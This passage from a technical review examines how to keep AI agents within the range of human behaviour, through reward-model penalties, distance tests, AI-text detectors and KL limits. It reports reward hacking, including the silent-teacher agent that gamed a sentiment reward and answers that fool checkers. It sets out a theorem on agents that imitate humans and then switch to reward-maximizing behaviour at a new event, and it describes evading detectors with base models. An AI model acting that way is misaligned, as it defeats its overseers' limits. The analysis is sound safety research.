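| Reward model | 79.3% / 71.5% | 11.5% / 8.5% | 17.3% / 1.7% |
| Penalty only | 81.3% / 80.3% | 13.6% / 11.9% | 22.9% / 22.1% |
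| Reward and penalty | 82.6% / 81.1% | 12.3% / 10.1% | 18.5% / 11.0% |

The penalty prevented most of the loss on GSM8K. Accuracy ended 1.5 points below its peak, although Yu and colleagues describe it as improving steadily with N. On the two harder sets, the reward model was so unreliable that ignoring it and choosing the most ordinary-looking answer worked best.

The choice of target network mattered a lot. When a randomly initialized network replaced the reward model's features, accuracy at N = 512 was at most 74.9%, compared with 71.2% for the reward model alone in that comparison and 81.0% for caution. No setting with random features raised peak accuracy above that of the reward model alone.

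More accurate predictors did not improve detection. The two most accurate, with a reconstruction loss of 0.127, ended at 80.2% and 78.4%, while four simpler ones with losses of 0.242 to 0.281 ended between 81.3% and 82.2%. Yu and colleagues suggest that a very good predictor also reproduces the features of unfamiliar answers. A developer therefore can't choose the predictor by its training loss. Yu and colleagues could use the correct answers to the problems to see which version worked, but human support has no such answer key.

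Part of the improvement comes from formatting. The prompt asked for the final number after a particular marker. In one example, the reward model ranked a long, wrong answer without the marker first out of 1,000, and adding the penalty moved it to 996th. Yu and colleagues note that on easier problems most answers contain the right number, and that the penalty filters out those in the wrong format. Comparing the penalty with a rule that discards answers without the marker would show how much of the gain comes from formatting, but they compare it only with other sampling methods.

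The experiment supports using predictor error to make best-of-N safer against a flawed reward model, but it provides little evidence about human support. The reference set is the language model's own answers, so an accepted answer resembles what this model usually writes on grade-school mathematics, including its usual mistakes. The search was also weak, since an output with a one in a million chance per draw would appear in only about one in 2,000 searches of 512 draws.

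Yu and colleagues prove a result for a simplified case in which the reward model is exactly right along familiar directions and wrong only in others. The predictor's error then depends only on the unfamiliar directions, and penalized selection does better than ordinary best-of-N. But the selected output's true reward keeps growing with N, because outputs can lie ever further along the familiar directions without being penalized, like the point (1000, 0) in the earlier example. This is desirable when the aim is a better answer, but a test of human support should eventually reject such an output, since at some point it is better than anything a person would produce.

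### Training against a distance

Training can optimize a score much more strongly than selection can. Wang and colleagues trained agents with the reward exp(−σL), where L is the predictor's error, so the reward was highest when an agent stayed close to the expert's behavior. In a driving simulator, agents trained this way on one human demonstration drove an average distance of 4,825 before a collision, on a track of length 7,485. Agents trained only to copy the demonstration averaged 1,033. The reward was close to zero in near-collisions, which the human driver had avoided.

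This is good evidence that an agent can learn from an estimate of human support without immediately finding the estimate's errors. But the task was simple, with 24 numbers describing the situation and two controls, and no other reward gave the agent a reason to depart from the human's behavior. *Support-weighted Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2020) found that the method does worse with sparse expert data. *Coupled Distributional Random Expert Distillation for World Model Online Imitation Learning* (2025) warns that the method may struggle when the agent starts far from the expert, or in large learned representations, which include text embeddings.

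Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, trained language models to maximize a reward minus a competing distance penalty, r − γD. Here r is the reward, γ sets the weight of the penalty, and D is a response's Mahalanobis distance from the responses the model gave before reward training. They measured D in a narrow layer of the reward model, trained to discard information irrelevant to human preferences. Responses that GPT-4 labeled as exploiting the reward model were clear outliers in that layer. In an ordinary reward model's embeddings, outliers did not reliably correspond to such responses.

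GPT-4 compared answers from two versions of Llama2-7B, one trained with the penalty and one without. It preferred the penalized model's answers by 39% to 16% on prompts about harmful requests and by 28% to 24% on requests for help, with the rest tied. The share of outlying responses also stayed low throughout training, but this is weak evidence because training penalized the same distance that defines an outlier. GPT-4's labels are a more independent check, though its instructions covered only known problems such as excessive caution, irrelevance and repetition.

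A distance penalty is lowest at the center of the reference set, but almost no reference outputs lie there if the embeddings have many dimensions. An optimizer that drives D² toward zero therefore produces unusually average outputs. Setting both a minimum and a maximum for D², as in a typical-set test, would catch these outputs.

### Different outputs with the same embedding

Two outputs with the same embedding have the same Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbor distances, so a test based on either distance must accept both or reject both. A predictor that takes the text itself as input may still tell them apart. Nearly identical embeddings are usually enough to cause an error. If the embedding is an average over 500 tokens, changing one token moves it by 1/500 of the change in that token's vector, plus any effect on the vectors of the other tokens. A page of payment instructions with one wrong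 digit in the account number would therefore send the money to someone else but have almost the same embedding as the correct page.

An optimizer can also make larger changes cancel out by pairing strange passages with others whose vectors deviate in the opposite direction, as in Hofmann and colleagues' example, which leaves the average unchanged. With Mahalanobis distance, moving in a direction where human outputs vary widely increases the distance only slightly. Starting from the mean, a shift of 10 units adds 100 to D² if the standard deviation in that direction is 1, but only 1 if the standard deviation is 10. If one such direction reflects skill, an output somewhat better than any human's may be only slightly further from the mean than the best human work.

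The optimizer's gain depends on where its reward comes from. In Miao and colleagues' method, the reward and the distance both come from the same narrow layer. A human-like response and an inhuman one with the same vector in that layer therefore earn the same reward, so training does not favor the inhuman one. In Yu and colleagues' method, the reward model computes its score from the same activations that the predictor is trained to match, which may partly explain why those features worked better than random ones.

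If the reward instead depends on something the embedding leaves out, such as whether a program passes its tests or whether a payment arrives, the optimizer can search among outputs with acceptable embeddings for the one with the highest reward. The correct factors of the 600-digit number would also pass the distance test, because a network that cannot factor should not place them further from the reference set than wrong factors of the same length.

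## Classifiers trained to tell human text from machine text

Unlike a likelihood threshold or a distance test, which needs only examples of what it should accept, a classifier also needs examples of what it should reject. A developer collects human and machine texts, trains a network to tell them apart, and accepts a new output if the network classifies it as human. The same method works on recordings of agents' clicks and keystrokes. Companies already sell such classifiers as AI-text detectors, but their customers want to know who wrote a text, whereas a membership test should establish whether a human would have written it.

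### What an ideal classifier learns

Suppose that the developer trains on equal numbers of human texts, drawn from a distribution P, and machine texts, drawn from a distribution Q. For each text x, the classifier outputs a score D(x) between 0 and 1, which estimates the probability that x came from the human class. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is −log D(x) for a human text and −log(1 − D(x)) for a machine text. On average, the text x contributes this much to the loss:

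−½ [P(x) log D(x) + Q(x) log(1 − D(x))]

The derivative with respect to D(x) is zero when P(x)/D(x) = Q(x)/(1 − D(x)), so the score with the lowest loss is

D(x) = P(x) / (P(x) + Q(x))

This score depends only on the ratio of P(x) to Q(x). Le Lan and Dinh recommended a ratio of this kind, and here machine text is the background distribution. The ratio avoids the coordinate problem of density thresholds, but it does not measure how often humans write x. A text with a human probability of 10⁻⁶ and a machine probability of 10⁻³ scores 0.001. A text with a human probability of 10⁻¹² and a machine probability of 10⁻¹⁵ scores 0.999, even though humans write it a million times less often.

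The ideal score's one exact connection to support is that it is zero for any text that the machine sometimes writes and humans never do. If neither humans nor the machine ever write x, both terms of the loss are zero for x whatever D(x) is, so the score is arbitrary. In practice, it depends on how the network extrapolates from other texts.

Extrapolation can go wrong even when the ratio is correct. Suppose a classifier uses a single feature, here called x, that follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centered on 1 for human texts and on −1 for machine texts. The logarithm of the ratio is then 2x. A text at x = 1, the human average, scores 0.88. A text at x = 10 scores 0.999999998, although it is nine standard deviations from the human average and no human will ever write it. An optimizer that maximizes the score would push x upward, away from the machine average and past the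 edge of human support.

For estimating support, the best machine text would come from a model that imitates human text. Under Hewitt and colleagues' smoothing mixture, such a model's next-word distribution might be 80% the human distribution P and 20% near-uniform noise U. For single words, the ideal classifier score is then P/(1.8P + 0.2U), which is zero outside human support and rises steadily with the human probability, up to about 0.56. A cutoff of 0.26 would test for effective support by accepting roughly those words whose human probability is at least a tenth of their probability under the noise.

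However, this ideal classifier would identify the source of a word correctly at most 60% of the time, because most of the model's words are words humans would also use. That accuracy is too low for a commercial detector. Longer texts are easier to classify because the model's errors accumulate, but very high accuracy requires machine text that differs a lot from human writing.

### A game between a classifier and an agent

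In Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano considers how to train an agent to play a video game as well as possible without doing anything a human wouldn't. He compares his proposal with a 2004 method by Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng, which learns from an expert's demonstrations:

1. A classifier learns to separate the human's play from every strategy the agent has found so far.
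2. The agent uses reinforcement learning to find a new strategy that the classifier labels as human.
3. The two steps repeat until the classifier can't separate the human from a mixture of the agent's strategies.

Abbeel and Ng used linear classifiers on a fixed list of features and assumed that the agent could optimize any linear reward as well as the human could. Under those assumptions, the agent always copies every quirk of the human's play that a linear function of the features can measure, and it never outperforms the human.

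The classifier has to train against all of the agent's earlier strategies as well as its latest one. Suppose the human turns left at a fork half the time. An agent that always turns left is easy to recognize, since only the human ever turns right, so the agent switches to always turning right. A classifier trained only on this latest strategy would treat left turns as human, the agent would switch back, and the cycle could repeat indefinitely. If the classifier trains against both strategies with equal weight, it can't tell the agent's turns from the human's, and the agent can match the human by mixing the two strategies equally.

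Each round also adds machine examples in places where the score was previously a guess. In the one-feature example, the agent would move to x = 10, and the next classifier would learn that only machines go there. This is the main advantage of the game over training a classifier once.

Training an agent against a classifier can fail when the agent cannot copy the human exactly. In Christiano's example, the human sometimes collects a star and the agent cannot learn to. The classifier might then learn the rule that a player who collects a star is human. An agent trained on that rule keeps trying for stars and may end with very few points, even if it could have scored as high as the human by ignoring them.

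The density ratio explains why. If humans collect the star in 60% of games and the agent never does but otherwise plays exactly like them, a game without a star scores 0.4/1.4, or about 0.29. A cutoff of 0.5 would reject all of the agent's games, although 40% of human games look the same.

Christiano proposes that the human inspect the classifier, see that it relies on stars, and adapt by no longer collecting them and playing for points in other ways. The classifier then retrains on the new demonstrations and has to find another difference. In harder games, a person may struggle to move the way the agent does, so Christiano suggests having the person direct an AI-controlled character with instructions such as "move to point X".

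If humans produce the new demonstrations without AI help, the reference set stays within human support but leaves out behavior the agent can't copy. With AI help, the demonstrations show what an assisted human can do. Christiano considers this an advantage because performance could then go far beyond unaided human ability. But if the classifier is supposed to limit the agent to what humans would do unaided, using AI-assisted demonstrations changes that limit.

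### Error rates on ordinary text

Detectors of AI text now make very few errors on ordinary human writing. Pangram, which sells one of the most widely used detectors, released version 4 in 2026. In the company's own tests, version 4 detected 99.66% of AI text and wrongly flagged about one human document in 24,000, according to The Decoder's *Pangram says its new AI text detector makes only one mistake* (2026). eesel AI's *Pangram 4 review* explains that the human documents were a million English web samples, so the detector wrongly flagged about 41 of them.

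Other researchers have checked these claims. Visokay, Pan and colleagues ran Pangram 4 on web pages from before 2022, when language models wrote hardly any web text (*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, 2026). Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues tested version 4.1 (*Frontier models need only one text*, 2026), though one of them works for Pangram. The research group Epoch AI tested three detectors on passages by established bloggers, fiction writers and scientists. *Pangram 3.1* (Emi, Thai and colleagues, 2026) gives the company's error rates by genre for an earlier version.

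| Human texts | Detector | Flagged as AI | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 web samples | Pangram 4 | 0.0041% | eesel AI |
| 20,100 web pages | Pangram 4 | 2 (0.01%) | Visokay and colleagues |
| 9,687 documents | Pangram 4.1 | 0 | Desai and colleagues |
| 9,687 documents | Gemini 4 Carbon | 1 (0.01%) | Desai and colleagues |
| 495 passages | Pangram 3.3.2 | 0 | Epoch AI |
| 495 passages | GPTZero | 0 | Epoch AI |
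| 495 passages | Originality.ai | 19 (4%) | Epoch AI |
| Academic English | Pangram 3.1 | 0.03% | Emi and colleagues |
| Poetry | Pangram 3.1 | 3.50% | Emi and colleagues |

The outside checks are too small to confirm a rate as low as 0.0041%, but they are consistent with it. Two errors in 20,100 pages fit a true rate between about 0.001% and 0.036%, and finding no errors in 9,687 documents implies a rate below about 0.03%.

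Error rates can also differ widely between kinds of writing, which an average hides. Pangram 3.1 flagged human poetry more than 100 times as often as academic English, and 16 of Originality.ai's 19 errors were on fiction. Error rates also depend on how uncertain cases are counted. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested GPTZero and Pangram on essays that applicants submitted before ChatGPT existed. Both detectors rarely labeled these essays "AI", but errors were much more common when a "mixed" label also counted as AI.

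Desai and colleagues gave general-purpose models that had not been trained as detectors one document at a time and asked who had written its prose and who had come up with its ideas. The models had no tools and no comparison examples. One of them, Gemini 4 Carbon, detected 97% of fully AI-generated texts, the same as Pangram 4.1. On a sample of 860 documents, accuracy at identifying who wrote the prose rose from 55% for GPT-4o, a 2024 model, to 94% for Claude Fable 5.2.

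The signs a model uses to detect AI text can become outdated. *Represented but misread* (2026) asked language models to judge chat messages, some by students and some by AI models imitating a private group chat. Most of the models with assistant training treated long words, many nouns and difficult sentences as signs of AI. The AI messages in these chats were less formal than that stereotype, so the rule misled the models. The paper suggests that the models may have learned the stereotype from older AI writing, although its data can't test this directly.

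All these error rates cover only mistakes on texts that humans actually wrote. For a membership test, rejecting a machine's text is also a false rejection if some human would have written it. *Base Models Look Human To AI Detectors* (Xu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a machine-written news item about police officers who built a "crime scene" out of sand during a training exercise. A reporter could easily have written it, but GPTZero and Pangram both gave it a 0% probability of being human-written.

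If a detector that flags more than 99% of AI text were used to restrict an AI assistant's output, it would block nearly everything the assistant writes, including sentences that thousands of people might have written. An AI text that the detector misses is a false acceptance only if no human would have written it.

### Why text from base models passes

A base model is an imitative model without further training as an assistant. Xu and colleagues compared base models with instruction-tuned versions, which developers have trained further to follow instructions. They took the first sentences of 256 human passages and 256 AI passages, had each model continue them, and scored only the continuations.

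When the base Llama-3-8B continued openings written by humans, GPTZero put the average probability that the continuations were human-written at 96.7%, and Pangram put it at 98.8%. For the instruction-tuned version, the averages were 30.3% and 17.1%. The pattern was similar after AI-written openings and with another family of models. When Xu and colleagues trained the instruction-tuned models further on ordinary web text, the scores rose much of the way back. They conclude that the detectors respond mainly to the effects of assistant training and to the surrounding context, rather than to machine authorship in general.

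In *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs*, Anand, Singh and colleagues (2026) added human continuations of the same openings. They used abstracts, fiction, opinion pieces, college essays and news, and kept only machine continuations within 20% of the length of the human continuation. Pangram flagged 98.5% of the texts from models with assistant training and 9.2% of those from base models. GPTZero flagged 84.5% and 2.9%, respectively.

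They also measured how closely each text matched a large collection of writing from before 2023. For every word in a text, they found the longest sequence starting there that also appears in the collection, and averaged the lengths. In all five genres, the average was highest for human text, lower for base-model text and lowest for assistant text. The gap between humans and base models is hard to interpret, because the collection may include some of the human texts. The comparison between base models and assistants doesn't have this problem, so it is better evidence that assistant training moves text away from common human phrasing.

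Base-model text could pass as human because it lies inside human support, or because detectors have learned to recognize assistant style, which base models lack. Several findings fit the first explanation. Base models learn to imitate people, and their text shares more phrases with human text. Larger base models, which imitate better, also seem to pass more often. *Agents Can Use Base Models to Evade AI Detection* (Dhingra and Pruthi, 2026) reports that Pangram 4 flagged 10 of 30 continuations by the base Llama-3-8B and 1 of 30 by a base model four times its size.

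But a test of human support should also accept most assistant text, and the detectors reject it. Differences in style are enough to explain this. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *Is It Human, or Is It AI?*, language models use present participial clauses, such as "leaning on his agility", at two to five times the human rate, and instruction-tuned models differ most from humans in style. Suppose human pages average two such clauses, machine pages average six, and clauses occur independently. An ideal classifier that used only this count would give a page with six clauses a score of 0.07, although about one human page in 60 has six or more.

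Assistant style therefore better explains the gap between base models and assistants. Much base-model text probably lies inside human support, but a detector classifying it as human adds little evidence for this. If most of the detector's machine examples are assistant output, a high score mainly means that an assistant would be unlikely to write the text, so nonsense could also get one.

A better experiment would test detectors on text that lacks assistant style and that no human would plausibly write, such as the scrambled sentences LeBrun and colleagues used. Anand and colleagues removed incoherent base-model continuations before scoring the rest. This made their comparison of styles fairer, but it also removed the outputs most likely to show whether detectors reject such text.

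Training a model against a detector's score raises the share of its texts that pass that detector. In *Team DArgk at the 2026 ELOQUENT lab*, Tommasel and Rodriguez (2026) found that the improvement came from shorter, simpler language and only partly carried over to other detectors.

### Altered text and the limits of retraining

Researchers often test detectors on altered machine text and unaltered human text. Grammar checkers and formatting tools alter human text too, so *Attacking Only Half the Data* (Shill and Nandi, 2026) applied every alteration to both human and machine text. The study tested nine detectors from the research literature on two collections of documents, with cutoffs that flag about 1% of unaltered human text.

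One alteration inserted invisible characters. When only the machine text contained them, the AUROC of a simple likelihood detector rose from 0.752 to 0.996, which looks like near-perfect detection. When both the human and machine text contained them, it fell to 0.576. The detector flagged 98% of the altered human documents in one collection and 100% in the other.

The apparent improvement came from the design of the test. If only machine texts contain an alteration, any score that responds to the alteration will seem to distinguish machine text from human text. Across both collections, AUROC rose in 39 of the 162 combinations of detector and alteration when Shill and Nandi altered only the machine text, and 31 of those gains were statistically significant. No significant gain remained when they altered the human text too.

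A detector that does better on clean text can do worse on altered text. Replacing the language model inside one detector with a stronger pair of models raised its AUROC on clean text from 0.828 to 0.854, but also raised the share of altered human documents it flagged as machine-written from 2% to 99.9%. Short length also caused errors, with another detector flagging 61% of human texts cut to 50 words. The study didn't test Pangram or GPTZero, so these rates may not apply to them.

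Removing the invisible characters before scoring brought the likelihood detector's false rejections back to about 1%. Other failures require new training data. *SnapJudge* (Huang, Pruthi and Dhingra, 2026) studied mathematical writing, using proofs and other passages from papers that predate ChatGPT. The researchers removed one passage at a time and had a language model write a replacement from the rest of the paper, producing about 47,000 pairs of human and AI proofs. The table shows how many proofs by leading models each method detected when given either the papers' typesetting code or text extracted from the finished pages.

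| Method | Typesetting code | Extracted text |
|---|---|---|
| Pangram 4, standard labels | 36% | 32% |
| Pangram 4, new cutoff | 88% | 66% |
| Classifiers retrained on mathematics | 94% | 88% |

Huang and colleagues set the new cutoff to flag 0.1% of the human passages. With typesetting code, changing the cutoff alone caught most of the AI proofs that Pangram had missed, so its scores already ranked most AI proofs correctly. With extracted text, retraining made a larger difference.

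Retraining can thus restore accuracy on an unfamiliar kind of text if someone can collect human and machine examples of it, but it can't separate texts that humans and machines write equally often. The human examples are also becoming dated. Huang and colleagues note that nobody can guarantee that text published online since 2022 is entirely human, so most detectors rely on older writing. A classifier trained on it may reject phrases that people have adopted since AI assistants became common.

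Christiano's remedy suggests another way to retrain a classifier to estimate support. Assistant style is the reverse of the star example, because it is a mostly harmless feature that makes machines easy to recognize. A developer could pay people to write in that style and add their work to the human class. The classifier would then have to rely on other differences and should reject fewer assistant texts that a person could have written.

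Removing the difference in style would not teach the classifier to recognize content beyond human ability. Huang and colleagues investigated why AI proofs are detectable and rejected the explanations that the proofs are a different kind of mathematics or contain more errors. In Desai and colleagues' sample, Pangram 4.1 labeled as human 96% of the texts that people had written in their own words from a model's ideas. Those labels are correct about the prose, but a classifier that judges prose would also accept a machine's proof that no human could have found if a mathematician wrote it up.

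## Regularizing an agent toward an imitation of humans

A KL penalty limits an agent's whole policy (the probabilities with which it chooses among actions in each situation), whereas the tests described so far evaluate its outputs. It does this by penalizing the agent for moving away from the policy of an imitative model. Developers who train language models on rewards have long used this penalty to keep them from drifting into strange text that happens to score well, and some game-playing programs use one to keep their search close to human moves. The penalty is no longer universal in language model training. The teams behind the open models GLM-4.5 and Olmo left it out, according to *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026).

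The penalty is KL(agent‖imitator), which averages over the agent's own actions. A developer can subtract it from the reward or cap it. If the imitator would behave in some way with probability s, an agent that always behaves that way has a KL of at least ln(1/s) nats. If the imitator gives a behavior zero probability, no finite cap allows it, so a penalty toward a perfect imitator would keep the agent within the exact support of human behavior.

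Real imitators hedge, however. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, argue that this hedging makes the penalty unreliable for a capable agent. (RL stands for reinforcement learning, and the rest of the title is the rule that the penalty is supposed to enforce.)

### Close to the imitator but far from the human

Their simplest example is a coin, where tails stands for an ordinary action and heads for an action that no human takes. The imitator gives heads a probability of 1%. Training minimizes the divergence from human to imitator, which here is −ln 0.99, or about 0.01 nats, so the imitator looks excellent. If the agent copies the imitator exactly, its divergence from the imitator is zero, but its divergence from the human is infinite, because 1% of the time it does something the human never does. This divergence stays infinite however close the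 imitator is to the human, as long as the imitator gives heads some probability.

This agent errs only once in a hundred tosses, so its behavior is less bad than the infinite value suggests. The danger is a reward that favors heads, because raising the probability of heads from 1% to 100% requires a KL divergence of only 4.6 nats.

The penalty works better if the reward does not favor the inhuman action. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) considers a checker that gives the same reward to correct answers and to answers that merely fool it. For each prompt, the policy that best trades off reward against the KL penalty has the same share of fooling answers among accepted answers as the starting model. But if the fooling answers score 0.5 higher and the penalty has a weight of 0.05, the exponential reweighting that Wu and colleagues derived multiplies their odds relative to correct answers by e^(0.5/0.05)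 = e¹⁰, or about 22,000, which turns odds of 1 to 1,000 into about 22 to 1.

In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) reject six published arguments that an advanced learner trained to imitate humans, without any reward, would pose an extinction risk. An imitator that assigns a terrible action a one-in-a-billion probability will almost never take it, while an agent that searches for reward may seek that action out.

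### Why new situations make inhuman behavior cheap

The coin example only shows what is possible. Theorem 1 of Cohen and colleagues explains, for an idealized learner, why an imitator with a lot of data would give meaningful probability to actions that no human takes.

The learner is a Bayesian imitator. It holds many candidate models of the human and weights each one by its simplicity and its past accuracy in predicting the human. Its prediction is the weighted average of the models' predictions. The theorem covers the version called Solomonoff induction, in which the candidates are all the computer programs that could generate predictions, and a program L bits long starts with a weight of 2⁻ᴸ.

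Suppose such an imitator has watched people do office work for years, and that the year 2030 is about to begin. One candidate model predicts that people will carry on as before. Another predicts that they will carry on until 2030 and then do whatever maximizes the agent's reward. The second model is absurd, but both fit every observation. The proof generalizes this example:

1. Take any event E that has never happened, and any candidate model. Build a modified model that makes the same predictions until E occurs and then follows a policy with nearly maximal reward.
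2. The modified program is longer than the original by at most Δ bits, because it only has to add a description of E, a description of the reward and a search procedure. Its starting weight is therefore at least 2^(−Δ) times the original's.
3. Until E happens, the two models make identical predictions, so no amount of data changes the ratio of their weights.
4. Every candidate has a modified version like this. When E first occurs, models that predict the reward-maximizing policy therefore hold at least a 2^(−Δ) share of the total weight.
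5. An agent that switches to that policy pays at most Δ bits of KL divergence, or 0.69Δ nats, however long it keeps going.

The bound on the extra length is

Δ = d + K(U) + K(E) + K(target)

where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes something. U is the utility function, which in reinforcement learning can simply add up the rewards and so is very short. The target specifies how much reward the search should aim for before it stops. (Formally, it is that amount multiplied by the imitator's probability for the history so far, and the bound is tightest when this product is easy to describe.) The constant d covers the code for the search itself. The theorem as printed divides by log 2 where the proof supports multiplying by it, which gives a looser but still valid bound in nats.

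The agent does not have to switch immediately. Because divergence adds up over time, it can imitate the humans closely at first, use almost none of its divergence budget, and save the rest for the first convenient event.

The theorem is more worrying for agents that run for a long time than for chatbots. If the switch takes 1,000 bits to describe, the bound is 693 nats. For an agent that takes a million actions, that is about 0.0007 nats per action, and a limit tight enough to prevent the switch would leave the agent little freedom to do anything else. But for a conversation of a few hundred words, a bound of 693 nats rules out very little.

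The theorem also does not show that the reward-maximizing policy is harmful. For that, Cohen and colleagues rely on other work, which argues that an agent with nearly maximal reward has probably taken control of how it is rewarded. Their own claim is that if near-maximal reward is unacceptable, a KL limit toward a Bayesian imitator must be very tight to prevent it.

### More data and other distances

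More training data helps only by leaving fewer simple events still to come. Once the data includes people working through the start of 2030, that date can no longer trigger a switch, and the agent has to wait for another event. The simplest remaining event therefore gets more complex as data accumulates, but by Proposition 2 its complexity grows more slowly than any computable function that grows without limit, including log t and log log t.

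The proof uses only the passage of time. After a trillion steps, the trillionth step is no longer new, but step 10¹⁰⁰ still is, and it takes only a few symbols to describe. Step 10 to the power 10¹⁰⁰ comes later and is hardly more complicated. However, the proposition allows the event to lie arbitrarily far in the future, and an agent that shuts down after a million steps will never reach most of these steps. For real systems, the stronger evidence is that new situations keep arising in other ways. Cohen and colleagues note that developers of self-driving cars still meet unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

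The trouble seems to come from how KL divergence treats small probabilities, but limiting total variation distance instead does worse. This distance measures how much probability has moved in total. Moving 5% of the probability counts the same wherever it goes, so an agent under such a limit moves it to whatever earns the most reward. By Theorem 2, every action whose probability rises above the reference policy's must be reward-optimal, even when the reference is the human policy itself.

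For example, suppose people choose A 60% of the time, B 40% of the time and C never, and that C earns the highest reward. A total variation limit of 5% lets the agent choose C one time in 20. A KL limit toward the true human policy rules C out. If an imitator gives C one chance in a million, choosing C one time in 20 gives a KL divergence of about half a nat. The KL limit is then weaker than it should be, but it still penalizes C for being rare. Chi-squared penalties and quantilizers, discussed with best-of-N selection, account for rarity in other ways.

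### A teacher who learns to say nothing

Nobody can run Solomonoff induction, so Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument on Mixtral-8x7B, an open language model. They set up a written conversation in which the agent wrote a teacher's lines and the unmodified base model wrote a student's. After each student reply, a small sentiment classifier scored how positive the reply was, from 0 to 1, and the agent received that score as its reward. An episode ended when the transcript reached 256 tokens. The KL limit kept the agent close to the same Mixtral base model.

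They first tried the usual method, which subtracts a fixed penalty for each token's divergence, but could not find a weight that worked. Once the agent found a good enough strategy, the reward far outweighed the penalty, and a penalty heavy enough to prevent this stopped the agent from learning at all. They then built a network that could not exceed a fixed divergence budget for the episode. At each token, the network sets how much of the remaining budget to use and mixes its own distribution with Mixtral's until the divergence matches that amount. The budget rose gradually during training to a final value of 10 or 20 nats. They trained three agents with a budget of 20 and four with a budget of 10, and discarded one of the four because it earned much less reward than the others.

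The agents with 20 nats learned to send empty lines. The student tends to answer an empty line from the teacher with another, which the classifier scores as neutral, or 0.5. A cheerful reply earns more, but empty lines are short and the agent collects a reward for each one. For example, using invented lengths, if a warm exchange takes 40 tokens and earns 1, while an empty one takes 8 tokens and earns 0.5, then 256 tokens hold about six warm exchanges, for a total reward of 6, or 32 empty ones, for a total of 16. The agents also switched from double to single spacing between lines, which fits more exchanges into an episode. The agents with 10 nats had too small a budget to change the spacing and only partly silenced the conversation, though they used almost the whole budget trying.

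The agent incurred most of the penalty in the first few replies. After that, silence added little to it, probably because a language model gives a phrase more probability each time it appears, as Holtzman and colleagues found in looping text. Once the agent has started the loop, the base model also predicts that it will continue. The policy in the proof of Theorem 1 similarly incurs a penalty when it switches and little afterward.

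GPT-3.5-turbo then compared pairs of transcripts. The table shows how often it favored the agent with the larger budget, counting the base model's budget as zero.

| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| Budget 20 against base model | 11.3% | 4.0% |
| Budget 10 against base model | 15.3% | 29.0% |
| Budget 20 against budget 10 | 17.7% | 14.3% |

The 95% confidence intervals are at most ±5.1 points. GPT-3.5 is a weak judge by current standards, but the differences are large and a silent teacher is not hard to judge.

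### Is the silent teacher outside human support?

An agent that always shows some behavior can stay within a limit of 10 nats only if the base model shows that behavior in at least one in e¹⁰ conversations, or about one in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 training conversations has a teacher who repeatedly doesn't reply to remarks like "I didn't want to bother you." If they are right, the agent's divergence from the people who wrote the training data exceeds 10 nats, even though its divergence from the base model does not. This would be the gap from the coin example, occurring in a real language model.

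The argument is plausible, but it depends on a guess about how often people do this, and it is strongest for an agent that is always silent. If an agent is silent in only half its episodes, the human rate must be below about one in two billion for the argument to hold. For the agents with 20 nats, which were much more consistent, the threshold is one in 485 million.

The training data also includes documents that aren't conversations. A worksheet with blank lines for a teacher and a student to fill in has this pattern, and a model of web text has to give some probability to a transcript turning into one. In that case, silence would be within the support of documents but outside the support of teachers. Counting could settle part of the question. If 66,000 human conversations of the right kind included no silent teacher, the human rate would be below one in 22,000 with 95% confidence.

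Cohen and colleagues say their experiment supports the claims that an imitator gives some probability to simple behavior its demonstrators would not show, and that an agent can exploit this with little penalty. It does not test their claim that policies with nearly maximal reward are simple because they maximize reward. Silence is probably close to optimal here, but it is simple for unrelated reasons. Mixtral is also not an explicitly Bayesian imitator, and they consider both the base model and the reward training too weak to show the full failure. The experiment used only one base model and one task, with a reward that nobody would want an agent to maximize.

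### Total and per-token budgets

For developers, the results from longer conversations suggest that a lower average divergence per token doesn't necessarily make an agent behave more like the base model. Cohen and colleagues continued training the agents on episodes of 512 tokens with the same total budgets, which halved the average divergence per token. The share of empty replies stayed about the same with a budget of 10 nats and rose with 20. Starting the silence still adds to the divergence only once, and a longer episode gives the agent more time to benefit from it.

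A limit of 10 nats over 256 tokens and one of 20 nats over 512 tokens both average 0.039 nats per token, but the agent is silent much more reliably under the second. Cohen and colleagues therefore advise developers to consider total divergence. A limit on the average also allows more total divergence as tasks get longer. At 0.039 nats per token, an agent that writes 10,000 tokens can diverge by 390 nats, which is enough to make it certain to do something the imitator would do once in 10¹⁶⁹ attempts.

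A tight total budget stops one kind of output that every earlier method allowed. In the factoring example, the correct factors have about 600 digits in total, each with a probability of 0.1, so always writing them takes about 1,380 nats. A budget of 20 nats is enough for only eight or nine digits.

However, the protection depends on the imitator being unable to solve problems that people can't. A program that factors numbers by trial division takes only a few lines, and Solomonoff induction counts a program's length but ignores its running time. In a situation it had never seen, the ideal imitator would therefore assign substantial probability to the human writing down the correct factors, and the agent's penalty for writing them would be about the same even for a number with 6,000 digits. Actual language models do a limited amount of computation for each token, so they can't yet assign much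 probability to answers they can't work out. As models get better at predicting what a brilliant or well-equipped person might do, the same budget will allow more behavior that ordinary people can't produce.

### An imitator that asks for help

The repair that Cohen and colleagues propose changes the imitator and keeps the KL limit. It comes from Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, who describe an imitator that acts only as far as all of its plausible models agree. It works in three steps:

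1. Rank the models by their current weight. Keep each model whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all the models ranked above it, where α is a small number that the developer chooses.
2. Give each action the lowest probability that any of the remaining models gives it.
3. These minimums usually add up to less than 1. With the leftover probability, ask the human to choose the action.

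Suppose four models have weights of 60%, 30%, 8% and 2%, and α is 0.1. The 30% model stays because its weight exceeds 9%, a tenth of the top two models' combined weight. The 8% model is dropped because its weight is below 9.8%, a tenth of the top three models' combined weight, and the 2% model is dropped too. The two remaining models predict what a person would do about a damaged file.

| Action | Model with 60% | Model with 30% | Minimum |
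|---|---|---|---|
| Repair the file | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Restore a backup | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
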